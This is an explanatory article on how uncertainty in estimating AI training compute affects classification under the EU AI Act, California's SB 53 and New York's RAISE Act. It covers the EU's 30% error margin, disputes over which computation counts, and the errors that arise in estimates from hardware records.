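# Measurement uncertainty in classifying AI models by training compute

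## What compute thresholds are and what the rules say about estimates

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have each adopted a law that gives developers extra duties when a model's training compute exceeds a fixed threshold.

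A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, the developer's computers run pieces of training data through the model, compare the output with the right answer, and shift the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. Each parameter requires a few operations for each piece of data, so the total number of operations grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example that uses a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes that training uses half of that speed. At that rate, one chip would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand chips would need a little over three weeks.

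Legislators are mainly interested in what a model can do, but capability is hard to write into a legal test, so they use the count of operations as a stand-in. When the Commission's AI Office, which implements the EU rules, asked for comments in April 2025, it judged benchmarks still too immature to serve as reliable criteria. Training compute combines model size and data in a single number, and a developer knows roughly what it will be before training starts because the chips have to be reserved in advance. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* called it an imperfect proxy but the best available for legal certainty. It is imperfect because a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only plays chess, and because better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations. For this reason, none of the laws relies on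 the count alone. Each adds a condition about the kind of model, and the EU also lets a developer argue that its model does not belong in the class.

A second difficulty is that developers have to estimate training compute from chip records or from the model's design, and both methods involve assumptions. Errors in the estimate hardly matter for most models, which are far from any threshold, but they can change which law applies to a model close to one.

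### The thresholds as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets one compute threshold in its own text. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider (the company that places it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An open-source licence no longer exempts the provider from the documentation duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

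The provider may rebut the presumption but carries the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The threshold is the main way into the class, but the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

The European Commission's guidelines, rather than the Act, set two further EU thresholds. Under the lower one, the Commission treats a model as a general-purpose AI model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile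 model below the threshold can still qualify.

A company that modifies someone else's model, for instance by training it further on its own data, becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the company takes on the systemic-risk duties as well. If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. This test is unusual because it compares two estimates, one of which may come from another company. An error in either estimate can change the result, although an error that inflates both by the same proportion cancels out.

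The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act but apparently left the compute thresholds unchanged. An overview by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, describes longer deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices, and various clarifications and simplifications, none of which suggests a change to the thresholds. The Commission can also adjust the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep pace with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does not appear to have done so by December 2026, or to have revised its July 2025 guidelines.

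California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, one trained on broad data for general use) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The law covers a developer from the start of training if the developer "intends to use" that much compute. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

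Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenues, including those of affiliates, exceed $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Only this group faces civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Misjudging training compute near 10^26 FLOP is therefore much more expensive for a large company than for a small one.

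New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the Californian definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) differs from California's mainly in its procedures. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

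### What the EU guidelines ask of an estimate

Of these regimes, only the EU's has detailed instructions for estimating compute. They are in an annex to the July 2025 guidelines and apply to all the EU thresholds. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

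Providers may use any method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The European Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are difficult to obtain, for example before training is complete. The same margin still applies after training, when providers have actual records and should be able to estimate more accurately. Providers should also document their assumptions, their method and "the associated uncertainties".

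The wording makes the provider's own judgement the test. On a plain reading, a provider whose figure later turns out to be 40% wrong may still have followed the guidelines if it honestly judged the figure to be within 30% at the time. The Commission could use the documentation to examine that judgement.

Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute they will use before the main training run begins. If "the estimated value" meets the 10^25 threshold, they should notify the Commission. If it does not, they should keep monitoring their actual and expected use in case the total reaches the threshold later. The notification should contain the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how it was calculated, including any approximations.

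Two significant figures are coarse just above the threshold, where the next value after 1.0 × 10^25 is 1.1 × 10^25, 10% higher. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the provider would report it as 1.0 × 10^25, which does not. The guidelines do not specify whether to round before or after comparing the estimate with the threshold. The sensible approach is to compare the unrounded estimate and round only for the report.

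Providers should document their analysis of the uncertainties, but the list of items for the notification includes the method and the approximations without a statement of uncertainty. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold sends no notification, so the Commission sees that analysis only on request, even when the estimate is just below the threshold and the analysis matters most.

### How the 30% margin came about

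The April 2025 consultation draft had no 30% margin. Instead, the AI Office proposed that approximations would be presumed valid if they changed the final result by less than 5%. The two numbers measure different things, so the change from 5% to 30% was not a sixfold loosening. The 5% figure applied to approximations, such as leaving a small term out of a formula, and did not limit the error of the estimate as a whole. If the presumption covered each approximation separately, a provider could have made five, each lowering the result by just under 5%, and ended up with an estimate about 23% too low. Uncertain inputs, such as a guess at how heavily the chips were used, could have added more error.

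The final text is therefore stricter in that it limits the overall error, but looser in that the limit is wide and depends on the provider's judgement. It also allows any estimation method, while the draft offered two, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. The request for two significant figures was already in the draft.

The final guidelines also changed the thresholds. The draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that several of its reference models, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. For modifiers, the draft always used a third of the relevant legal threshold, which the final guidelines keep only as a fallback. The draft also had a second route into the systemic-risk class, which applied if a modifier's own compute plus that of a smaller original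 model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but the final section on modifiers omits it.

A worked example that appears in both the draft and final guidelines shows how one assumption can change an estimate. It describes an image-generation model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, with the same assumed peak speed in both versions. In the draft, the AI Office assumed that the chips ran at 56% of that speed and estimated 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In the final guidelines, it assumed 50% and gave the result as 10^23 FLOP, exactly the new threshold for a general-purpose model. The change lowered the estimate by about 11%, to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP before rounding.

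### Estimation error in the US statutes

SB 53 does not mention estimation error. It prescribes no counting method, sets no tolerance, and does not require transparency reports to include training compute. It provides a defence for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, but only for statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its own framework. The defence does not cover a developer's conclusion that its model is below 10^26 operations.

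From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department is not required to consider the accuracy of the compute figure separately, although outside verification would be hard without some agreement on it.

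New York's definitions, duties and penalties likewise make no allowance for error in the count. The original RAISE Act came closer. Alongside the 10^26 threshold, it had a test based on the cost of the compute, which the New York State Senate text defined "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". That standard of reasonableness applied to estimates of dollars, not operations. The 2026 amendment replaced the whole article, and the current definition of a frontier model has no cost test. New York's new office can decide what information a disclosure statement must contain, so it could presumably ask for a compute estimate and its uncertainty.

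### A worked example: an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for describing how wrong a figure may be. Suppose a developer estimates a model's training compute at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under the EU threshold.

The *error* is the estimate minus the true value. If the estimate is 0.90 × 10^25 and the true value is 1.05 × 10^25, the error is −0.15 × 10^25. The developer doesn't know the true value, so it can't calculate the error, but it can judge how large its errors are likely to be and whether they tend to go in one direction.

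*Bias* is a tendency to miss in the same direction. If the developer's records leave out some of the later training runs, the estimate will be too low, and repeating the calculation with the same records will not correct it. Other errors, such as those from rough readings of how busy the chips were, are as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it.

*Standard uncertainty* is the remaining doubt expressed as a standard deviation. Suppose the developer has corrected the biases it knows of and puts the standard uncertainty at 0.1 × 10^25. Multiplying by 2 gives the *expanded uncertainty*, 0.2 × 10^25, and an interval from 0.7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25. If the errors follow a normal distribution, such an interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, a percentage called the confidence level.

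The interval lies on both sides of the threshold. On these assumptions, the true value has roughly a 16% chance of being above 10^25. If it is above and the developer treats the model as below, the developer avoids systemic-risk duties that should apply. This is a *false exemption*. The opposite mistake is a *false classification*. A developer with an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 and the same uncertainty has a 16% chance that the true value is at or below the threshold, in which case it would take on duties that the presumption does not require.

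### What the guidelines leave open

The most important omission is a confidence level for the 30% margin. If the Commission means an expanded uncertainty at 95%, the standard uncertainty must be no more than about 15%. If it means a standard uncertainty, the true value could lie outside the margin nearly a third of the time. It could also mean an outer limit that the error should never exceed. Two providers could therefore each report a figure "within 30%" with very different confidence in it. The text also gives no instruction on bias, so a provider that chose the low end of every plausible assumption might still judge its result within the margin.

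The guidelines also have no rule for an estimate whose interval straddles the threshold. If a provider estimates 0.9 × 10^25 with a possible error of 30%, the true value could be above the threshold. The reference to "the estimated value" suggests that the provider should compare only its central figure with the threshold, in which case it would not notify. But the guidelines do not say whether a provider may disregard the upper part of its interval or must take it into account.

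The Act makes no exception for a provider that reasonably misjudges whether its model exceeds the threshold. Article 51(2) refers to the computation actually used for training, not the provider's estimate. A model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP therefore meets the condition even if its provider carefully estimated 0.9 × 10^25, an error well within the 30% margin. If the European Commission later discovers this, it can designate the model, and the duties then apply from when the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. The Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify it. The guidelines do not specify how far a careful, documented estimate would protect the provider.

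## Deciding which computation counts

Before a developer can estimate training compute, it has to decide which operations to count. Two developers could train identical models in the same way, keep perfect records of every chip, and still report different figures if only one counts the computation used to generate its synthetic training text. Better records would not remove the difference, because each figure is correct under a different definition of training compute.

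Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition" of the quantity. For example, a surveyor cannot measure a river's width to better than a few metres until someone specifies the water level, however good the instrument. The JCGM therefore calls definitional uncertainty the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of a given quantity, which only a more detailed definition can reduce.

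The AI Act gives little detail. Under recital 111, an explanatory passage in its preamble, the cumulative count includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital gives three examples:

- pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text;
- fine-tuning, which is shorter, later training on selected material;
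- the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written.

In its guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to include and exclude but no exhaustive list, because training methods vary too much and change too quickly.

The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. The broad, cumulative definition applies when a provider assesses whether its model has systemic risk. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The same model can therefore have one figure for the 10^25 threshold and a lower one for the 10^23 threshold.

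### Four sets of counting rules

Three other groups have proposed counting rules. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study that does not represent the Commission's position. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives its recommendations in an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest count of the four.

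The comparison below involves three further techniques. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scorer (often a separate reward model) rates the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when they are needed.

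| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to the final model's parameters | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Excluded if other models could reuse the data | No specific rule | Counts |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded if reusable | No specific rule | Excluded if already openly available |
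| Training a distillation teacher | Excluded | Excluded, but running the teacher counts | No specific rule | Counts, unless the teacher is an open resource |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Excluded, unless the two models train each other | No specific rule | Counts |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded | Excluded | Count |
| Evaluations | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Excluded | No specific rule | Count, unless they serve only to reduce risks to society |
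| Recomputation | Excluded | No rule in the annex | Excluded | Counts |

The sharpest disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating a reusable collection of synthetic text meets neither condition. They argue that such a collection is like any other dataset, and that a developer that makes its own data should not have a higher compute count than one that buys it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation. The Commission's rule is easier to defend under the Act as written.

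Generation counts under their test when it is part of the training loop. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

The four sets of rules also differ on models built from other models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest contributor, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because they consider that combining models mostly draws on existing capabilities. No measurement could resolve this tenfold difference.

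### Casper and colleagues' seven principles

Casper and colleagues worry that developers can exploit a narrow definition, so their first principle is to count everything the developer spends upstream of the final system. Distillation particularly concerns them because a student model can acquire capabilities that took a lot of compute to develop, while its own training appears to use little. They note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million, learned partly from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, whose training the budget left out. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's 2025 draft with counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training.

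Under two of the principles, developers may exclude compute used to create existing open resources and compute used solely to reduce risks to society, such as by training a model to refuse criminal requests. Regulators may still want to count the compute for open resources that the developer itself released recently, for instance within the previous six months. The remaining four principles allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised report that a regulator can audit, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and call for regular updates to the thresholds and standards.

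Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work to avoid penalising developers for reducing risk, but would require developers to justify each exemption. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable. This objection is weaker for safety testing, which does not change the model.

### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 14 trillion tokens, and the model has 100 billion active parameters (those that take part in processing each token). A common approximation is 6 operations per active parameter for each training token and 2 for each token the model generates. Pre-training therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

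During reinforcement learning, the model generates 3 trillion tokens and trains on 1 trillion of them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the same factors separately to generation and training. By this method, each takes 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

Some of the pre-training text came from another model with 200 billion active parameters, which generated 5 trillion tokens that the developer has kept private. Generating them took 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

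Under the Commission's rule, the model's total is 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. Erben and colleagues' rule leaves out the synthetic data, which puts the same model at 0.96 × 10^25, below the threshold. The Commission's rule would also give 0.96 × 10^25 if the synthetic data were publicly accessible.

The figure could be much higher under Casper and colleagues' rules. If the developer had trained the 200-billion-parameter generator itself, also on 14 trillion tokens, that training would add 1.68 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would then be 2.84 × 10^25 FLOP, not counting any experiments.

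The compute total for reinforcement learning also depends on whether it includes the reference model, an unchanged copy that some methods run to keep the trained model from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this pass and counts 10 operations per parameter for each generated token when the model trains on all of them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8, for generation and training alone, though part of the difference may reflect different training methods. In the example, running a reference model over all 3 trillion generated tokens would add 0.06 × 10^25 FLOP and raise the lower total from 0.96 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

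The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not specifically address the compute used to run them. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the compute used for scoring as negligible when simple rules score the answers, but as substantial when a model judges the intermediate steps of an answer. Under the Commission's general rule, the compute used to run a reward model should probably count because its scores shape what the model being trained learns.

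### How large the disputed items have become

These choices mattered less when the AI Act was drafted. Pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by the research organisation Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that compute for this kind of reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

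Later accounts also report growing use of reinforcement learning but do not give its share of training compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" from larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that the leading laboratories were concentrating on scaling it up further. Most developers do not publish a breakdown of compute by training stage, so the current share in the largest models is uncertain.

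*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) itemises the compute used in a much smaller project, in which the information company Thomson Reuters developed an existing open model further. Chen, Parker and colleagues followed the Commission's hardware-based method and calculated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger of the two Thomson models. Reinforcement learning made up about 44% of this, including nearly 6% for chips running the models that scored answers. The share is high partly because someone else had already done the original pre-training.

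Chen and colleagues compared their total with the 10^25 threshold without adding the original model's compute. The Commission's guidelines appear to require adding it, because their cumulative count includes the compute used to produce the weights a developer starts from. The original model has 17 billion active parameters. Training it on, say, 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the reported total. The sum would still be well below the threshold, but the omission would be larger than any plausible error in the chip records.

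There is less evidence on synthetic data. Epoch AI estimated that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and called phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The ratio in the worked example is almost the same, 24%, so the example illustrates heavy use of synthetic data rather than typical use.

Failed experiments may use even more compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that developers spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. Casper and colleagues' rule could therefore more than double some totals, although a developer would have to decide how to divide the compute from experiments that benefited several models.

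### What compute metrics miss

A broader definition would address only part of Epoch AI's criticism of compute metrics. It would include more of the compute used for teacher models, synthetic data and reward models, but a simple sum would still count every operation equally, regardless of how much it improved the model. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which it believes was based on GPT-4o. With probably less than 10% extra compute, reasoning training and longer thinking time raised the score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI judged that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

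Coding tools and web access can also make a model more capable in use without further training, so no rule based on training compute will capture their effect. Epoch AI still considers compute useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny. For that purpose, it is more important to define compute consistently than to find a perfect definition.

### Should the tolerance margin cover definitions?

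A tolerance margin should cover numerical error, not the choice of what to count. The European Commission allows a 30% margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, but that reason doesn't apply when a developer leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic data. In the worked example, the developer knows that its figure is 2 × 10^24 FLOP too low under the Commission's rule, so it should correct this bias.

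If the margin covered the omission, the developer could report 0.96 × 10^25 and describe it as accurate within 30%, because the full figure is only 21% higher. The omission would then use up most of the margin before counting any error in the chip records or token counts. It would also make reported figures hard to compare, since a regulator could not tell whether two developers had measured differently or counted different things.

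The opposing view is that numerical error and definitional choice cannot be cleanly separated. The JCGM classes definitional uncertainty as a component of measurement uncertainty, so a complete statement of uncertainty should include it. Erben and colleagues go further and use numerical error to help set the definition. They would let developers leave items out of detailed tracking if together they total less than 20% of training compute, a cut-off derived from the typical disagreement between two estimation methods. In the worked example, reinforcement learning is 12.5% of the lower total, so it could fall below this cut-off.

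A log of chip use may not show how much time went to training, scoring or evaluation, in which case the developer has to estimate the split that the definition requires. Some research also contributes to several models, and no list of rules will divide all of it neatly among them.

These are good reasons to let the margin cover some doubt about definitions, but only where the rules are unclear or the records cannot separate the items. They do not justify leaving out a large item that the rules name and the developer can estimate. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would make this workable. The developer would list each activity, explain why it was or was not counted, and apply the 30% margin to the total of the items that the rules include. Where the rules are unclear about an item, such as running a reward model, the developer could give the total both with and without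 it.

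## Estimating from hardware records

Once a developer has decided which operations to count, it can estimate their number from records of the chips that performed them. The European Commission gives this formula in its guidelines:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reached. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

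Erben and colleagues recommend this method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals little about the model's design. But Epoch AI says in *Estimation*, which documents how it fills gaps in its database of models, that it prefers to count operations from the design where it can, because hardware-based estimates usually require guessing utilisation. Developers can look up the other three factors, although each is prone to its own errors.

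### Chips and running time

Job logs, scheduler records or cloud bills give the number of chips and the running time, often as a single figure in chip-hours. Random error is small because developers know fairly precisely what they reserved. The usual mistake is to include reserved chip-hours that the developer did not use for training, which makes the estimate too high.

The AI company Reflection gives unusually full hardware records in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each of its racks holds 72 chips. Training used 64 of them, while the other eight served as spares and ran lower-priority work. Pre-training used 6,144 chips, which corresponds to 96 racks, so counting whole racks would give 6,912 chips, 12.5% too many. The run lasted 21.9 days, but Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them.

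Leaving out a training stage makes the estimate too low. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, using more than twice the chip-time of pre-training. Most of those chips were generating the model's attempts rather than updating its parameters, and they probably ran at a different utilisation, so the developer needs separate records for them.

Very large clusters produce too many records to submit in full. Erben and colleagues note that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and suggest that regulators accept averages for chip participation, utilisation and running time instead of a log for each chip.

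### Peak speed

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows that NVIDIA's figure for its H100 chip, 989 trillion FLOP per second, is the product of 132 processing blocks, 4,096 operations per block per clock cycle, and 1.83 billion cycles per second. The peak speed is fixed and has no random error, but an analyst can easily pick the wrong figure.

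Using the wrong clock speed or confusing closely related chips can change the estimate by about 10%. The H100 has a higher clock speed of 1.98 billion cycles per second that does not apply to the 16-bit matrix arithmetic used in most training, and using it would inflate the peak by 8%. Chen and colleagues used 2,250 trillion FLOP per second for NVIDIA's B200, while Pedersen and colleagues give 2,500 trillion for the related GB200.

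Using the wrong chip speed from a datasheet can also throw the estimate off by a factor of two. Datasheets often quote the speed with sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip half the multiplications when half the parameters in each small group are zero. This speed is double the ordinary "dense" speed. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that an asterisk may be the only sign that a figure assumes sparsity, and that the sparse figure is relevant only to running a finished model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the published figure for a 72-chip rack by 72 to get the speed per chip, then by two to get the dense speed.

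The second mistake is to use the peak for the wrong number format. Chips calculate faster with numbers that take up fewer bits. The H100's peak doubles from 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers to 1,978 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and the peaks of some newer chips double again with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not state the format, so the estimate could be off by a factor of four. Under the European Commission's guidelines, operations count equally in every format, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers should use the 8-bit peak without discounting for the lower precision.

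Many training runs mix number formats. Pedersen and colleagues calculate the effective peak for these runs as a harmonic mean of the formats' peak speeds, weighted by the operations in each format. If an H100 performs half its operations in 16-bit and half in 8-bit arithmetic, the effective peak is about 1,319 trillion FLOP per second. A simple average would give 1,484 trillion, which is 12.5% too high, because the 16-bit operations are slower and take up more of the running time.

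An error in the peak cancels out if the developer measured utilisation against the same peak. A chip that achieves 400 trillion FLOP per second runs at 40% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak, and multiplying either percentage by the corresponding peak gives 400 trillion. The estimate is off by a factor of two when a developer combines a utilisation figure from one source with a peak from another that assumes the other format. In one run that Pedersen and colleagues monitored, switching from mixed formats to 16-bit arithmetic left the speed roughly unchanged, but the reported utilisation rose because it was measured against a lower peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, so utilisation can exceed 100%.

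### Utilisation

The European Commission defines U as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual type of AI chip). This could mean the share of time a chip is busy, which monitoring tools display as GPU utilisation, or the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into training arithmetic, which is called model FLOP utilisation (MFU).

GPU utilisation can be much higher than MFU. A chip waiting for data from its memory may be busy while doing little arithmetic, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that GPU utilisation can then stay high while MFU falls. If a chip is busy 95% of the time but has an MFU of 25%, using the utilisation figure makes the compute estimate 3.8 times too high. Even a chip doing constant arithmetic does not reach its peak speed. When Pedersen and colleagues ran large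 matrix multiplications continuously on an H100, limits on power and heat kept the average clock speed at about 74% of the maximum.

Only MFU makes sense in the formula, because multiplying peak speed by busy time does not give the number of operations performed. Erben and colleagues support this reading by defining U as achieved speed divided by peak speed. But a developer that copied the utilization figure from its monitoring dashboard could still say it had followed the guidelines' wording.

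Chen and colleagues' estimate for the larger Thomson model may illustrate the problem. They used utilisation figures measured for each stage on a smaller model and obtained 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the result at an assumed 30% utilisation. Their total at full peak speed was 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the estimate implies an average utilisation of about 65%. That would be a very high MFU for a project that spent much of its compute on reinforcement learning, so some of the utilisation figures may be closer to busy time than to MFU.

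Training software normally calculates MFU by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. The random error is very small. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports an average speed of 558 trillion FLOP per second per chip, with a standard deviation of 0.3% across runs.

Systematic error is more serious, because the operations per token come from a formula that may not suit the model. Pedersen and colleagues found a 288-chip job that reported an MFU of 54%, apparently one of the highest on NVIDIA's clusters. Counters built into the chips indicated 26%. The model was a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and the software's formula used too large a width for these sub-networks. Correcting the formula lowered the reported MFU to 18%. Some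 software tools err in the other direction by counting a combined multiplication and addition as one operation. Datasheets count it as two, so the estimate would be half the right size.

Chip counters provide a check on utilisation that does not depend on the model's design. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation by multiplying the share of cycles in which the matrix units are active by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. In controlled tests, after they corrected for padding (extra zeros that chips process to fill out fixed-size blocks), the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation in at least 95% of cases. Across 608 real training jobs, the average gap between the counter-based estimate and reported model FLOP utilisation (MFU) was 6.2 percentage points, but it was below 5 for groups of jobs using 768 or more chips.

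### Why uncorrected records usually give too high a figure

Chip counters include every operation, even those that should not count toward training compute. Padding typically adds 2–3% for large, well-aligned matrices and at most about 9%. Recomputation, which the Commission lets providers exclude, adds much more. Pedersen and colleagues describe an image and video generation model for which the software reported an MFU of 26%, while the counters indicated 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. For a legal estimate, however, 26% was the appropriate figure, and using the uncorrected counters would have inflated the result by about 31%.

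Idle time inflates the estimate when a developer measures utilisation while training is running smoothly and then applies it to the whole period. Beam's pre-training recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median delay before the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, and returning to 90% of normal utilisation took a median of 34 minutes. Steps that Reflection kept accounted for 77% of the 21.9 days.

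These records give three different estimates for the same run, all using a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second:

| Utilisation used | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 21%, measured during steady running | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 18%, averaged over all steps, including slow restarts | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 18%, applied only to the 77% of time spent on steps kept | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The first estimate is about 50% higher than the last. The last estimate is close to the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implied by the model's design, and it leaves out steps that the chips performed but Reflection discarded after a failure. The guidelines do not cover discarded steps, but these probably do not need to be counted, because they contributed nothing to the final model.

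Failures do not always have this large an effect. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3 reduced MFU by only about 1%. Because the effect varies between runs, the correction has to come from the run's own logs.

According to Erben and colleagues, current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for processes that share a chip, so a developer may attribute all of the chip's work to one model. If the processes use different number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak performance for the smallest format, accepting that this may overestimate compute. Training on dedicated chips avoids both problems.

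### Published utilisation figures from 2025 and 2026

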